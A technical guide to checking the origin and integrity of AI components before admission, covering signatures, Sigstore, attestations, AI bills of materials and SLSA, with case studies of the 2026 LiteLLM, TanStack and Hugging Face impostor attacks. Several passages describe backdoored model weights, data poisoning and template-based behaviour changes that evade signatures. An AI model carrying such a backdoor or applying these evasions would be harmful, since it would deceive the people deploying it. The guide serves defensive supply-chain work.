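# Verifying the origin and integrity of AI models, datasets, software, firmware and hardware before admitting them

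## What a check of origin can and cannot prove

Checking the origin of an AI component means establishing who made it, how they made it, and whether anyone has altered it since. A component is anything an organisation takes in from outside, such as a software package, model, dataset, firmware image, chip or board. The practice comes from software security, where developers sign packages and record how they built them. It has spread to AI because most organisations make only a fraction of what they run. An organisation checks origin before deciding on admission, which means letting the component into the trusted zone, the set of machines and stores in which people use components without checking them again.

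When a team runs one of IBM's downloadable Granite models on its own GPU servers, IBM has made only a small part of what the team relies on. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, arrive as a set of large files through a hub that IBM does not run. With them come configuration files, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads) and usually a template that formats conversations for the model. To load the model, the team installs a serving library, which pulls in many packages by other developers. To save memory, it may use a copy that a third party has quantized, which means rewriting the weights at lower numerical precision. It may also add a public dataset for further training. The GPUs, boards, drivers and firmware come from several manufacturers.

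### The tools, in the order the team meets them

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. In practice, it changes if any bit of the file changes. The team hashes each weights file after downloading it and compares the result with the value IBM published. A match shows that the downloaded file is identical to the one IBM hashed, but only if the expected value came from a trustworthy source. If the team copies that value from the download page, an attacker who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too.

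A signature deals with that weakness. The publisher keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key, which lets anyone check that the holder of the private key approved exactly these data. Because a model release has many files, publishers usually sign a list of them. The format that OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, has standardised for models, and that NVIDIA applies to its own releases, puts the hashes of weights, configuration files and tokenizers into one manifest with a single signature. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, tells the recipient to validate the signature, take the expected hashes from the manifest, recompute the hashes of the files on disk, and accept the files only if every hash matches. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions also tell the team which signer to expect, identified by an address at ibm.com.

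Some keyed checks look like signatures but prove less. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a tool that checks model files before loading them, with an optional HMAC, a keyed hash that uses a secret shared by producer and verifier. Anyone who can verify such a value can also make one. In the tool's evaluation, a holder of the shared key could authenticate replacement content, and an attacker could reuse an old record that had once been valid. An HMAC is useful between two machines of the same team, but it cannot prove that a file came from an outside producer such as IBM.

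Even with a proper signature, the team needs some reason to think that the public key belongs to IBM. One such reason is a certificate, a signed statement in which a certificate authority binds a public key to an identity. The Python Package Index (PyPI), from which the team gets its serving library, relies for certificates on Sigstore, an open-source signing project that is also used for models. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes the steps. The signer proves its identity to a login provider and receives a token. It sends the token and the public half of a new key pair to Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate. After signing, the signer can discard the private key instead of guarding it for years, but everyone has to trust the certificate authority.

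This is why transparency logs exist. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signatures in which later deletion or alteration can be detected. Sigstore keeps one log of certificates and another of signing events, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can verify a model's signature against the log of signing events. In the team's case, the log lets IBM notice a signature in its name that it never made, if somebody at IBM is watching the log. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* says that private repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting service, use a separate Sigstore instance without a public log.

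An attestation is a signed statement about a component or a machine. For the serving library, the team can ask for an attestation that names the repository, the commit and the automated workflow behind the package. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes attestation for machines. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine. One source of such evidence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area that isolates a program and can attest to which program it is running. A customer with confidential prompts could require this evidence before sending anything to the team's servers.

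Each of these chains of checks rests on a root of trust, which is the hardware or key that the chain itself cannot check. On the team's servers, it is typically a key or a piece of fixed code that the manufacturer put into a chip. Measured boot begins there, and each start-up stage records the hash of the next before running it. The team can choose whose root of trust to rely on, but it has to rely on one.

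### Four questions that run together

People who call a model "verified" may mean that nobody has altered the file, that they know who published it, that they know how the publisher made it, or that it is safe to use. Checking these claims requires different tools, and a signature cannot prove that a model is safe.

| Question | What answers it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the file? | A hash from a trusted source, or a signature; a TEE's attestation extends the answer to the program now running | Changes made before the hashing or signing |
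| Who published it? | A signature with a certificate; a transparency log helps to expose false ones | Whether the publisher deserves trust, and whether a thief was using its identity |
| How did the publisher make it? | An attestation from the build or training process | Whether the inputs were harmless and the build machine sound |
| Is it safe to use? | Testing, scanning and review, all of them partial | Behaviour that no test set off |

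CoSAI divides signed claims similarly. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs used to produce it, and a property claim gives another fact, such as a benchmark score. Each ends with "as attested by identity A". Property claims are the most relevant to safety and are worth having, but a signed test score is still only an assertion by the producer. The signature identifies who made the assertion and prevents anyone from editing it without detection. CoSAI therefore has the recipient decide whether to trust the identity before checking the signature, and withdraw that trust if a claim proves false.

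Signature verification takes the public key, the hash of the file and the signature, and returns accept or reject. None of these inputs describes what the file does, so a harmful file can have a valid signature. If a publisher signs weights that contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, the correct result is still "accept". PyPI warns that an attestation shows where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it", and GitHub gives a similar warning about its own attestations. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) extends the point to the contents of an attestation. A valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the statement, but it does not show whether the claims in it are true or whether it omits relevant facts.

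A signature also covers only the files that were signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) evaluated a common arrangement in which publishers sign the weights or the packaged software but not the templates and metadata. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour through a template without invalidating any signature. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use prevents this attack, but the paper finds that open model hubs rarely work this way. Quantized copies raise a related problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that a dishonest converter can validly sign its own backdoored copy, and no signature links that copy to the one the original maker signed.

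The value of a signature therefore depends mostly on what the recipient expects beforehand. Requiring IBM's signature over all the files of a Granite model excludes much more than accepting any valid signature, which would admit anything that anybody has signed.

### Who might have interfered

The simplest attacker is an impostor who publishes under a name that looks right. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor had copied the genuine description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script, which on Windows machines fetched a program for stealing passwords. The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000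 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-like patterns. The script contained a function whose name suggested a checksum test, but the function switched off a security check and downloaded the attacker's command. A hash from the impostor's own page would have matched the files. A team can expose an impostor by checking that the publisher is the one it meant to deal with, which a repository's popularity cannot confirm.

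Someone who steals publishing credentials can get past that comparison, because the name is genuine. In March 2026, two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, appeared on PyPI. An advisory circulated by Openwall (2026) traces them to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner. Willison (2026) thought the attackers had probably used stolen PyPI credentials to publish the packages directly. Attestations can help if a project regularly makes them. PyPI notes that if one identity attested the earlier releases, a user who has seen them can automatically detect a new release that is attested by another identity or has no attestation.

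That signal disappears when the attacker works from inside the build system. On 11 May 2026 attackers compromised 84 package files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of web-development libraries, and the worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of the AI company Mistral. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, the project behind a widely used framework for grading build security, describes how the attack worked. A code contribution from outside ran with the trusted repository's privileges and planted malicious files in a shared cache. When the genuine release process later loaded that cache, the planted code took the process's identity token from memory and used it to publish the malicious packages. The resulting attestations were cryptographically valid and named the correct repository, workflow and build service, because the packages had come out of that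 pipeline. A policy that required the expected builder would therefore have accepted them. However, both workflow runs that published the packages had ended in failure, which was visible outside the attestations, and an alert on that combination could have shortened the exposure by hours.

Insiders and producers can do harm without breaking in. SLSA's list of threats includes an authorised person who makes an unauthorised change and a producer who intentionally writes code that harms the consumer. Evidence of who reviewed each change makes the insider's work harder, and so does early signing. CoSAI recommends an attestation at the end of training as well as one at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model between the two. If the producer intends harm, a record of origin does little except identify the culprit afterwards, because the identity and signature are genuine and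 the process may have run exactly as described. Only an examination of the component itself might reveal the problem, and model weights are hard to examine.

Finally, someone may intercept a product on its way to the recipient. Signatures work better against this attacker than against any other when the product is a file. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is true if the recipient checks the maker's identity and the signature covers every file. Even then, a distributor could supply an older release with known flaws, because its signature is still valid. Hardware is harder to check because a circuit board cannot be hashed. A person with access to a crate between the factory and the server room could rewrite firmware, add a part or substitute a similar board. Signed firmware helps against rewriting if the chip enforces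 the signature, but detecting a substituted board requires a secret inside the genuine chip or a physical inspection.

### The eight-nation guidance of March 2026

Governments have begun to treat all these components as one supply chain. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (6 March 2026) is the local publication of an Australian text co-sealed by agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its advice leaves each organisation to set priorities based on its own risk assessment. It divides an AI system's inputs into five groups: data; models; software; infrastructure and hardware; and third-party services. It also recommends that organisations keep bills of materials (machine-readable lists of a product's components) for both software and AI.

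The main worry for data is poisoning, which means malicious changes to the data that alter the behaviour of a model trained on it. The agencies advise keeping outside data on isolated systems and testing it before moving it to internal ones. For models, they also warn of malicious code in the saved file, malware hidden among the weights, and backdoors. They recommend file formats that cannot execute code, and a registry of the exact versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. For software, they warn of packages with confusingly similar names and cite a compromised AI library that installed cryptocurrency-mining malware on its users' machines in 2024. For third-party services, such as the hub or a cloud host in the team's case, they recommend assessing the vendor and using contracts that can include audit rights.

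The chapter on infrastructure and hardware is the thinnest. NCSC New Zealand and its partners say that most of the risks resemble those of conventional systems, but that AI accelerators add drivers and firmware that attackers can target. They recommend signed drivers, signed firmware and verified boot. This advice is sound, but the chapter gives no method for telling a genuine board from a substitute.

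The agencies write in the chapter on data that checksums, hashes and digital signatures verify integrity only against the source and do not cover modifications made before publication. The chapter on models refers back to this passage. For the team with its Granite model, IBM's signature therefore covers the files only from the moment of signing. If someone had slipped poisoned text into a training set months earlier, the signature would still verify.

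The agencies say that fuller records, which would show every change to a dataset since its creation, are still in development. Meanwhile, they recommend testing a model's behaviour before use and periodically afterwards, but warn that the comparison with reference data is invalid if someone has poisoned that data too.

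## Drawing the boundary and listing the components

The trusted zone begins at the first store from which other machines take components without checking them again. For the team with the Granite model, that might be an internal registry of models and packages. To test whether the registry is the boundary, the team can pick a running server and trace each file on it to its source. If the server downloads a tokenizer from the public hub every time it starts, that file never passes through the registry, and the trusted zone effectively includes the hub.

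*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate in front of the training, fine-tuning and deployment environments. The gate checks each component against a policy, then admits, blocks or quarantines it and records the decision. In the paper's walkthrough, a team takes a model and tokenizer from a public hub for fine-tuning. The release has no named signer and uses a format that can run code on loading, so the gate quarantines it. This is a position paper without measurements, but the choice of environments is sensible, because a team can easily treat a fine-tuning machine as a place for experiments even though the weights it produces may go into production.

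With a wide zone, the team checks each component only once, but a bad component can reach every machine inside. With a separate zone for each server, the damage stays local but the team repeats the same checks many times. For a small team, making one registry the only way in is probably the best compromise.

The team should also list servers and outside services, even though they never pass through a registry. A server crosses the boundary when somebody first connects it to the internal network. An outside service that the system calls over the internet affects the results without delivering any file.

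### Parts that are easy to miss

A changed tokenizer or chat template can alter a model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same, yet people often list only the weights. A configuration file can also make the loading library run Python code supplied with the model. For this reason, Tan and colleagues want every release to declare whether it includes custom code, converters or loaders. A converter is especially easy to forget if a third party ran it elsewhere and published only the result.

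The components around the model are the serving library with all its packages, the container image (a packaged copy of the software environment) and the GPU driver. Tan and colleagues record the image's hash, the exact package versions and the driver version in a training run's history, because all of these can influence the output.

The GPUs, network cards and disks run their own firmware below the operating system. So does the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's board that administrators use to restart and update the server remotely. A scan of the main operating system can miss the controller entirely.

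The team can catch many omissions by making the list in two ways and checking the first list against the second. It makes the first from the suppliers' documents and the files on disk. For the second, it loads the model on an isolated machine and records every file the software opens and every connection it attempts. To list firmware, the team has to query the devices directly.

### The G7 elements for AI

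The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* sets out a common structure for such lists, with the elements grouped into seven clusters. It was published on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. ANSSI, the French agency, announced it a day later in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), which credits the Italian and German agencies with negotiating the text.

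| Cluster | Elements | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: author, signature, tool, date, and relations between components |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system: producer, version, components, data flows, outside services |
| Models | 13 | Identity, producer, hash, training methods, licence, limitations |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Identity, hash, provenance, sensitivity, licence |
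| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, including firmware; a link to a hardware bill of materials |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, security policy, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operating figures such as uptime |

Only some of these elements help to establish origin. The model's producer field accepts several names, so it can list both the companies that pre-trained a model and those that fine-tuned it. The identifier is a key for looking up the model in databases, and the hash ties the entry to particular files. A list author without access to the files should mark the hash as unknown. For datasets, the provenance element covers the sources, collection method, processing and labelling steps, and creator, plus the generation method for synthetic data.

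The models cluster has no separate element for lineage, the record of which model another model came from. The G7 group puts lineage in the general description, next to capabilities and limitations. But the metadata cluster has a dependency relationship, which can record that one component is "largely derived from" another. The team should use that relationship, because a program can follow it more reliably than a sentence in a description.

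The G7 group mentions the tokenizer only as an example of input processing and doesn't mention chat templates. The team should therefore list the tokenizer and the template as components, each with its own hash. For hardware, the G7 group asks for a link to an existing hardware bill of materials, so the field stays empty if the manufacturer has not made one.

The group states that its elements are "not mandatory" and create no requirements or standards. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that a voluntary list cannot set a minimum. They also find some elements, such as security controls, too open-ended for organisations to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter baseline that lists each model's name, version, identifiers, hash, licence, supplier, origin, lineage and documentation. The supplier is whoever the organisation obtained the model from, and the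 origin is whoever created it. This distinction matters for the team's quantized copy, which came from a converter but began as IBM's model. The shorter baseline seems a better place to start, with the G7 list as a source of further questions for suppliers.

### The general elements of July 2026

AI systems are also software, so the G7 group intends its elements to add to the general ones for a software bill of materials (SBOM). The general elements changed eleven weeks later, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* on 29 July 2026. It replaces a 2021 list and adds fields for each component's hash, hash algorithm and licence. Other new fields record the SBOM's own signature, version and data format, the tool used to make it, and whether it was made before, during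 or after the build.

Authors should now include every component, including the packages that other packages pull in, whereas the 2021 list required only top-level dependencies. If a required field is empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. CISA and its partners also replaced "supplier name" with "component producer", because people had disagreed on whether a distributor counted as a supplier. They add no fields specific to AI and, like the G7 group, create no new legal requirements.

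Some of the general rules fit models badly. CISA wants exactly one producer per component, while the G7 group allows several. CISA defines a dependency as a component "necessary for the operation" of another. A quantized model runs without the original, so an SBOM author who reads this definition literally could omit IBM's model. CISA also lets SBOM authors exclude files that are not code, although they may include configuration files relevant to security. An author could therefore omit a tokenizer or a chat template. A team that asks suppliers for an SBOM should explicitly request lineage and these files.

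### CycloneDX and SPDX

CISA names two widely used data formats: CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) notes that both are now formal standards, CycloneDX through Ecma International and SPDX through ISO, although ISO adopted SPDX in 2021, before version 3. Both formats can now describe AI components.

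| What the list has to express | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with an optional model card inside it | An AI package, defined in the AI profile |
| A dataset | A component of type "data" | A dataset package, defined in the dataset profile |
| Trained on | A reference to the dataset in the model card | A "trainedOn" relationship from model to dataset |
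| Derived from | An ancestor in the component's "pedigree" field | A "descendantOf" relationship from the copy to the original |

The difference matters most for "derived from" relationships. In CycloneDX, a component's ancestry is part of its own entry. In SPDX 3, the relationship is a separate element that records who created it, so a reader can see whether the converter or somebody else claimed the link. Either format can record that a quantized file came from a Granite model, but the record doesn't prove that it did.

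The choice of format will often depend on the available tools. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that few tools generate AI BOMs to a standard, and offers a generator for SPDX 3. Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX for claims about a release. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used, interoperable format, so the team should be able to read both.

### How complete the lists are in practice

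Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much of an AI BOM a program can fill in from public information. They started with 2,942,466 public models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran an OWASP generator on each. The tool reads a model's repository, writes a CycloneDX file and scores it out of 100 for the fields present. The mean score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.70. These scores overstate completeness because one category, worth 20 points, covers basics such as the format name and serial number, which every file contained.

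Licences appeared in 73% of the files, links to source code in 59%, datasets in 39%, technical limitations in 17% and safety-risk assessments in 10%. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.22%, contained more than placeholder text.

Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 files. Model cards exist partly to record intended use, so the generator probably failed to extract it, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's logic may have affected which fields appeared. The 39% figure for datasets is better evidence, because the generator could find datasets when publishers declared them in a form it recognised. However, the study checked only whether a field was present, not whether its content was true.

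A high score is also weak evidence of origin. Many of the 269 models with the top score were redistributed or quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama, Qwen and Granite. Someone who converts a model can copy the original's good documentation without documenting the conversion.

### A worked example

Suppose the team uses a third party's quantized copy of a Granite model. The copy is a single file in GGUF, a common format for quantized models that also stores the tokenizer and chat template. The entries below are invented. "Declared" means someone has stated the information but the team has not confirmed it. "Verified" means the team has measured or confirmed it. "Unknown" means the team has no information.

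| Component | Field | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized file | Supplier | The converter's account on the hub | Declared |
| Quantized file | Hash | The team's own calculation | Verified |
| Quantized file | Derived from | The Granite release that the converter names | Declared |
| Quantized file | Conversion tool and settings | None given | Unknown |
| Original Granite release | Producer and hashes | IBM, by a valid signature over the file list | Verified |
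| Original Granite release | Training datasets | Names in the model card | Declared |
| Original Granite release | Dataset hashes | None given | Unknown |
| Chat template | Text | Identical to the copy that IBM signed | Verified |
| Tokenizer | Type and vocabulary | Details stored in the quantized file | Declared |
| Serving library | Version, hash and source | Package hash and attestation match | Verified |
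| Serving library | Compiled code inside its packages | None listed | Unknown |
| GPU driver | Version and signer | Valid signature from the manufacturer | Verified |
| GPU firmware | Version | The GPU's own report | Declared |
| Management controller | Firmware version | The controller's own report | Declared |
| Management controller | Firmware hash | No known-good value for comparison | Unknown |
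| Server board | Manufacturer and serial number | Label and delivery note | Declared |

The team has verified IBM's original release, but the server runs the converter's file, and only the declared "derived from" entry links the two. Without the marks, a reader could easily assume that IBM's signature covered the running model.

The firmware versions have a similar weakness, because a compromised device could report a false version. Both CycloneDX and SPDX allow extra notes, so the team can store each mark with the date and method of the check. It needs the date because a driver or firmware update makes the earlier check obsolete.

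### What a supplier's statement is worth

The main objection to bills of materials is that they record what the supplier says. A dishonest supplier can omit a dataset, and a careless one may not know what it used. Signing the list does not solve this, and CISA leaves checks of accuracy and completeness outside its minimum elements. Friedman and Leiserson add that many of the largest commercial model makers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They also concede that a list cannot capture what a system does at a given moment, such as when it calls outside tools.

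The objection is correct, but the list is still useful because the buyer can see from the declared entries what to verify. Once a converter has named the exact Granite release it used, the team can obtain that release and test the statement. If an entry is marked "unknown", the team knows what to ask the supplier. A false statement may give the buyer a claim under contract law.

The list also makes recall possible. After the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, an organisation with an SBOM for every server could search for the affected versions instead of inspecting each machine. If somebody found a backdoor in a base model, the "derived from" entries would identify its quantized copies. CISA wants recipients to be able to rule out being affected by a newly reported vulnerability if the affected component is not on their list. This is safe only if the list is complete, so if the supplier's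 list is shorter than the one the team made from its own machines, the team should use its own for recall.

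## Checking software packages and how they were built

In the worked example, the team's serving library was marked as verified because its package hash and attestation matched, which involves several separate comparisons. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, and each time the package would have passed some of these comparisons and failed others.

### Keyless signing with Sigstore

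People call Sigstore's method "keyless" because the signer has no private key to store. For a package that comes out of an automated workflow on GitHub, signing takes five steps:

1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, a short signed text that names the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag that started the run.
2. The signing program creates a key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which returns a certificate that binds the key to that workflow for ten minutes.
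3. The program uses the private key to sign the package's hash, or a statement containing the hash.
4. It sends the result to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signing events, and receives a proof that the entry is in the log. Rekor or a separate timestamping service confirms the time.
5. The program publishes the signature, certificate and proof together.

To verify the package, the recipient's program checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and that the signature is valid for the certificate's public key and the package's hash. It then checks the log proof and confirms that the signing time falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The certificate expires before most people install the package, but it only had to be valid when the package was signed.

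Anyone with an account that Sigstore accepts can pass all these checks, including an attacker who signs a doctored copy of the serving library from a new GitHub repository. The recipient must therefore specify the expected identity, such as the release workflow in the library's real repository, and the login provider that should have confirmed it. Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, requires both values for a keyless check.

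The team should take the expected identity from the project's documentation or from releases it has already examined, never from the new signature. It should require an exact match, because a rule that accepts any repository with "litellm" in its name would also accept an impostor's.

### The statement and its envelope

A signed hash doesn't record how the publisher made the file. In-toto, an open framework for supply-chain records, defines a statement that can hold this information. The statement's "subject" lists files and their hashes. Its "predicate" contains claims about those files, and its "predicate type" identifies the kind of claim so that a program can interpret it.

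The signer puts the statement in a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which holds the statement's exact bytes, a label for their format, and one or more signatures covering both. A verifier can check the signatures before interpreting the content, and nobody can change the label to make a program misread the bytes without invalidating the signatures.

The predicate type matters in practice. PyPI's basic publishing attestation has an empty predicate, so it only links a file to the identity in the certificate. A build record is a different type, called SLSA provenance. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, lists its contents as the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, the environment, and the hashes of dependencies. Here is an invented and shortened example:

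```
subject
  name:            servelib-2.4.1.whl
  sha256:          9f2c...e1
predicateType:     SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate
  buildDefinition
    buildType:     GitHub Actions workflow
    externalParameters
      repository:  example-org/servelib
      ref:         refs/tags/v2.4.1
      workflow:    release.yml
    resolvedDependencies
      source:      commit 41bd...07
  runDetails
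    builder id:    GitHub-hosted runner
    invocation:    run 8841, attempt 1
```

After checking the envelope's signature, the verifier makes these comparisons:

| Field | Compared with | What a mismatch can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject hash | The hash of the downloaded file | A record that belongs to another file |
| Builder id | The builders the team trusts, and the signer allowed to speak for each | A package built on somebody's laptop |
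| Repository | The project's real repository, letter for letter | A copy or a lookalike |
| Ref and commit | The release tag and the commit it points to | A build from an unreviewed branch |
| Workflow and other parameters | The values the project normally uses | An altered release process |

The verifier should also reject parameters it doesn't recognise, because an unfamiliar option could change what the build produces.

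### SLSA's build and source levels

A build record is only as reliable as the system that wrote it, and SLSA grades that system. Version 1.2 of the specification, from November 2025, has a build track with three levels above zero:

| Build level | Requirement | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of how it built the package | None reliably, since anyone can forge the record; it helps to find mistakes |
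| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changing the package after the build, or uploading one built elsewhere |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps | Interfering with a build from another build, or forging its record from inside |

These protections only help recipients who check the record. At level 2, someone who steals a publishing password can still upload a package, but can't produce the build service's signature for it. Level 3 addresses attacks like the one on TanStack by forbidding one build from inserting false entries into a cache that another build uses.

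The build track does not cover how source code is written and changed, so version 1.2 adds a source track with four levels. At level 1, the project keeps its code in a version control system. At level 2, the system preserves the history of protected branches and issues a record of how each revision was made. At level 3, the project must continuously enforce its own technical rules, such as requiring tests to pass before a merge. At level 4, a second trusted person must review every change to a protected branch. These requirements are meant to protect against rewritten history, changes that bypass the normal process, and a single dishonest or compromised developer.

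### Rebuilding a package from its source

A recipient can avoid relying on the build service by repeating the build. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Most software needs some work before this is possible, because the output tends to depend on details such as the current time, the name of the working directory or the order in which a disk lists its files. Once the developers have removed these differences, anyone can rebuild the package and compare hashes.

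Rebuilding software independently and comparing the result with the vendor's release can catch attacks that signature checks miss. In the SolarWinds case, intruders inserted malicious code into updates of the company's Orion product, which roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded, according to Enyedi. The updates had valid signatures because the company's own release process had signed them. A build from clean source would have produced a different file.

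The Linux distribution Debian has tested its archive for reproducibility for about a decade, and well over 90% of the packages in its recent releases have passed. The rate depends on the test, because building a package twice on Debian's own test machines is easier than reproducing the exact file that users download. Only the second test, which requires the original versions of every tool used in the build, protects users.

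Rebuilding everything is probably impractical for an AI team. Serving libraries often contain a great deal of compiled GPU code, and rebuilding it requires exactly the right compiler. A library written only in Python is easier to check because its package contains readable files that the team can compare with the tagged source. After the first attack, LiteLLM's developers compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the corresponding commits, and all 20 matched.

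### March 2026: stolen publishing passwords

The first LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua. Aqua disclosed a breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but this took a few days. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua as saying that the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

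On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used a Trivy service account to release a malicious version, 0.69.4. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also pushed it to 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action, the component that runs the scanner inside other projects' workflows. Tags can be moved, so a project that selects a tool by its tag can receive new code under an old version number, unlike a project that selects it by commit hash.

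LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's CEO and CTO, admit that the pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, that all its steps shared one environment, and that this environment contained long-lived passwords for PyPI and the Docker registries. They believe the compromised scanner read those passwords during a routine scan.

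The attacker then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded packages directly to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, with malicious code in one of the library's own modules. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after and added a startup file. In *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, Coopersmith (2026) passed on reports that this file ran a credential stealer every time Python started, even if the user never loaded LiteLLM. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware disrupted his machine.

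LiteLLM reports that the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours. LiteLLM's warning covers anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC without pinning its version, and a team searching its records should use that window because it is the longest. Users of the official Docker image were not affected because its build pinned the version of every dependency.

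### October 2026: a hijacked release pipeline

After March, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, in which a project registers with PyPI the repository and workflow that may publish its packages. When the workflow runs, it presents an identity token like the one Sigstore uses, and PyPI gives it an upload credential that expires after a few minutes, so there is no permanent password for a compromised scanner to steal. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images with a stored Cosign key and announced plans for SLSA build records.

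Trusted publishing removes a developer's direct route to PyPI, but a developer who can change and start the release workflow can still publish through it, as the October attacker did. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a post on Mozilla.ai's blog about a competing library, therefore overstates the protection when it claims that with trusted publishing "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package".

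The trouble began on 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which quotes LiteLLM's own analysis of the causes, reports that the team noticed the mistake and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. With that token, the attacker ran workflows that stole similar tokens from two engineers. (Early press reports, based on LiteLLM's first guess, said that the tokens had leaked through log files. LiteLLM has since replaced that account.)

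LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a particular laptop in its office. That requirement might still have stopped the release, but IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* explains that the team had widened the release rights that week so that two engineers could ship daily fixes. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off branch protection and force a changed workflow into the repository. The new workflow took its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm". One stolen account started the release, a second approved it, and a third deleted the workflow logs.

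LiteLLM (2026) wrote that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that several Docker tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", delivered the bad build from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. The security company Wiz put PyPI downloads at about 49,000.

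By these accounts, both exposures lasted less than three hours, but the consequences continued for much longer. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive stolen through the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. In October the thieves were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours.

### What each check would have found

The table applies the checks to the Python packages of both attacks, except for the row on the image signature.

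| Check | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Hash against the value on PyPI | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hash against a list of approved versions | Rejects | Rejects |
| LiteLLM's signature on the Docker image | No signatures yet; image unaffected | Accepts |
| Attestation from the expected workflow | None to check | Probably accepts |
| Source repository in the build record | No record | Rejects, if the record matches the one for the Docker image |
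| Package contents against the tagged source | Rejects | Rejects |

In March a missing attestation would not have looked suspicious, because LiteLLM's genuine releases had none either. PyPI's attestations depend on trusted publishing, which LiteLLM had not yet adopted. If LiteLLM had already been publishing build records at SLSA level 2, the stolen password would have been useless against users who required those records.

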